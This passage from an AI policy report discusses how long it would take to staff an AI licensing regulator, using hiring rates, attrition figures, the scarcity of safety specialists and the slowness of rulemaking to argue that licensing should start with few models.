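Legislators tend to set short deadlines for creating an office. The version of H.R. 9363 before the House Science Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Department 60 days to establish the renamed testing centre. A bill proposed in September 2025 would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme for testing advanced AI, including classified tests, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). That is enough time to name a director and open an office, but not to recruit 193 specialists.

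Britain has built its institute faster than almost anyone else. UK AISI opened in November 2023 and had more than 100 technical staff less than three years later, a net gain of roughly 35 a year. At that pace, a new regulator would take more than five years to reach 193 staff. The EU AI Office had 125 employees by late 2025, according to *Regulating AI Agents*, close to its goal of 140. But they worked across six units, and the safety unit had grown by only about 20 people a year as of mid-2026.

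Departures slow this down further. In 2026 the NRC expected to lose about 12% of its staff. If a new regulator hired 80 people a year and lost 12% of its existing staff each year, it would have 80 people after one year, 150 after two and 212 after three, and would pass 250 in the fourth. It would then need about 30 recruits a year to stay at 250, or 125 if everyone came for a two-year tour of duty.

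The US Tech Force hired nearly 500 engineers in less than a year, so government recruitment can be much faster. A regulator that took over CAISI's staff would start with perhaps 30 to 50 people. But new reviewers need time to learn the work, and they have few experienced colleagues to teach them.

A licensing law should therefore start with few models. If 15 of the first 80 employees were reviewers, they would have 22,500 hours a year, enough for five full reviews and three updates. The law could at first cover only the most capable new model from each leading laboratory, then extend to other models as the regulator grew. If it required all 36 reviews from the start, the regulator would have to approve models it had barely examined or delay most of the industry.

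### Shortages that money cannot cure

There may not be enough specialists to hire. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. That was a columnist's rough estimate, but even if it is too low by half, a regulator with 193 technical posts would need to hire a large share of them, including some from the teams that make developers' models safer. Higher pay would only move these people between employers. Training assurance engineers and security specialists from other industries would add to their number, but it would take a year or more.

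Nationality rules shrink the hiring pool further. European Commission staff must be EU citizens, and the AI Office is also under pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, according to Transformer. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small. Even if it paid more, the Commission could not hire an American or British biologist. Governments could relax such rules for some posts, but they would have good reason to keep them for work on secret weapons tests.

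A regulator also needs rules that its reviewers can apply, and these take time to write even with enough money. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). An AI regulator would have to define how much remaining doubt about a model is acceptable, which is harder. Until it does, two equally good reviewers could read the same safety case and reach opposite decisions.
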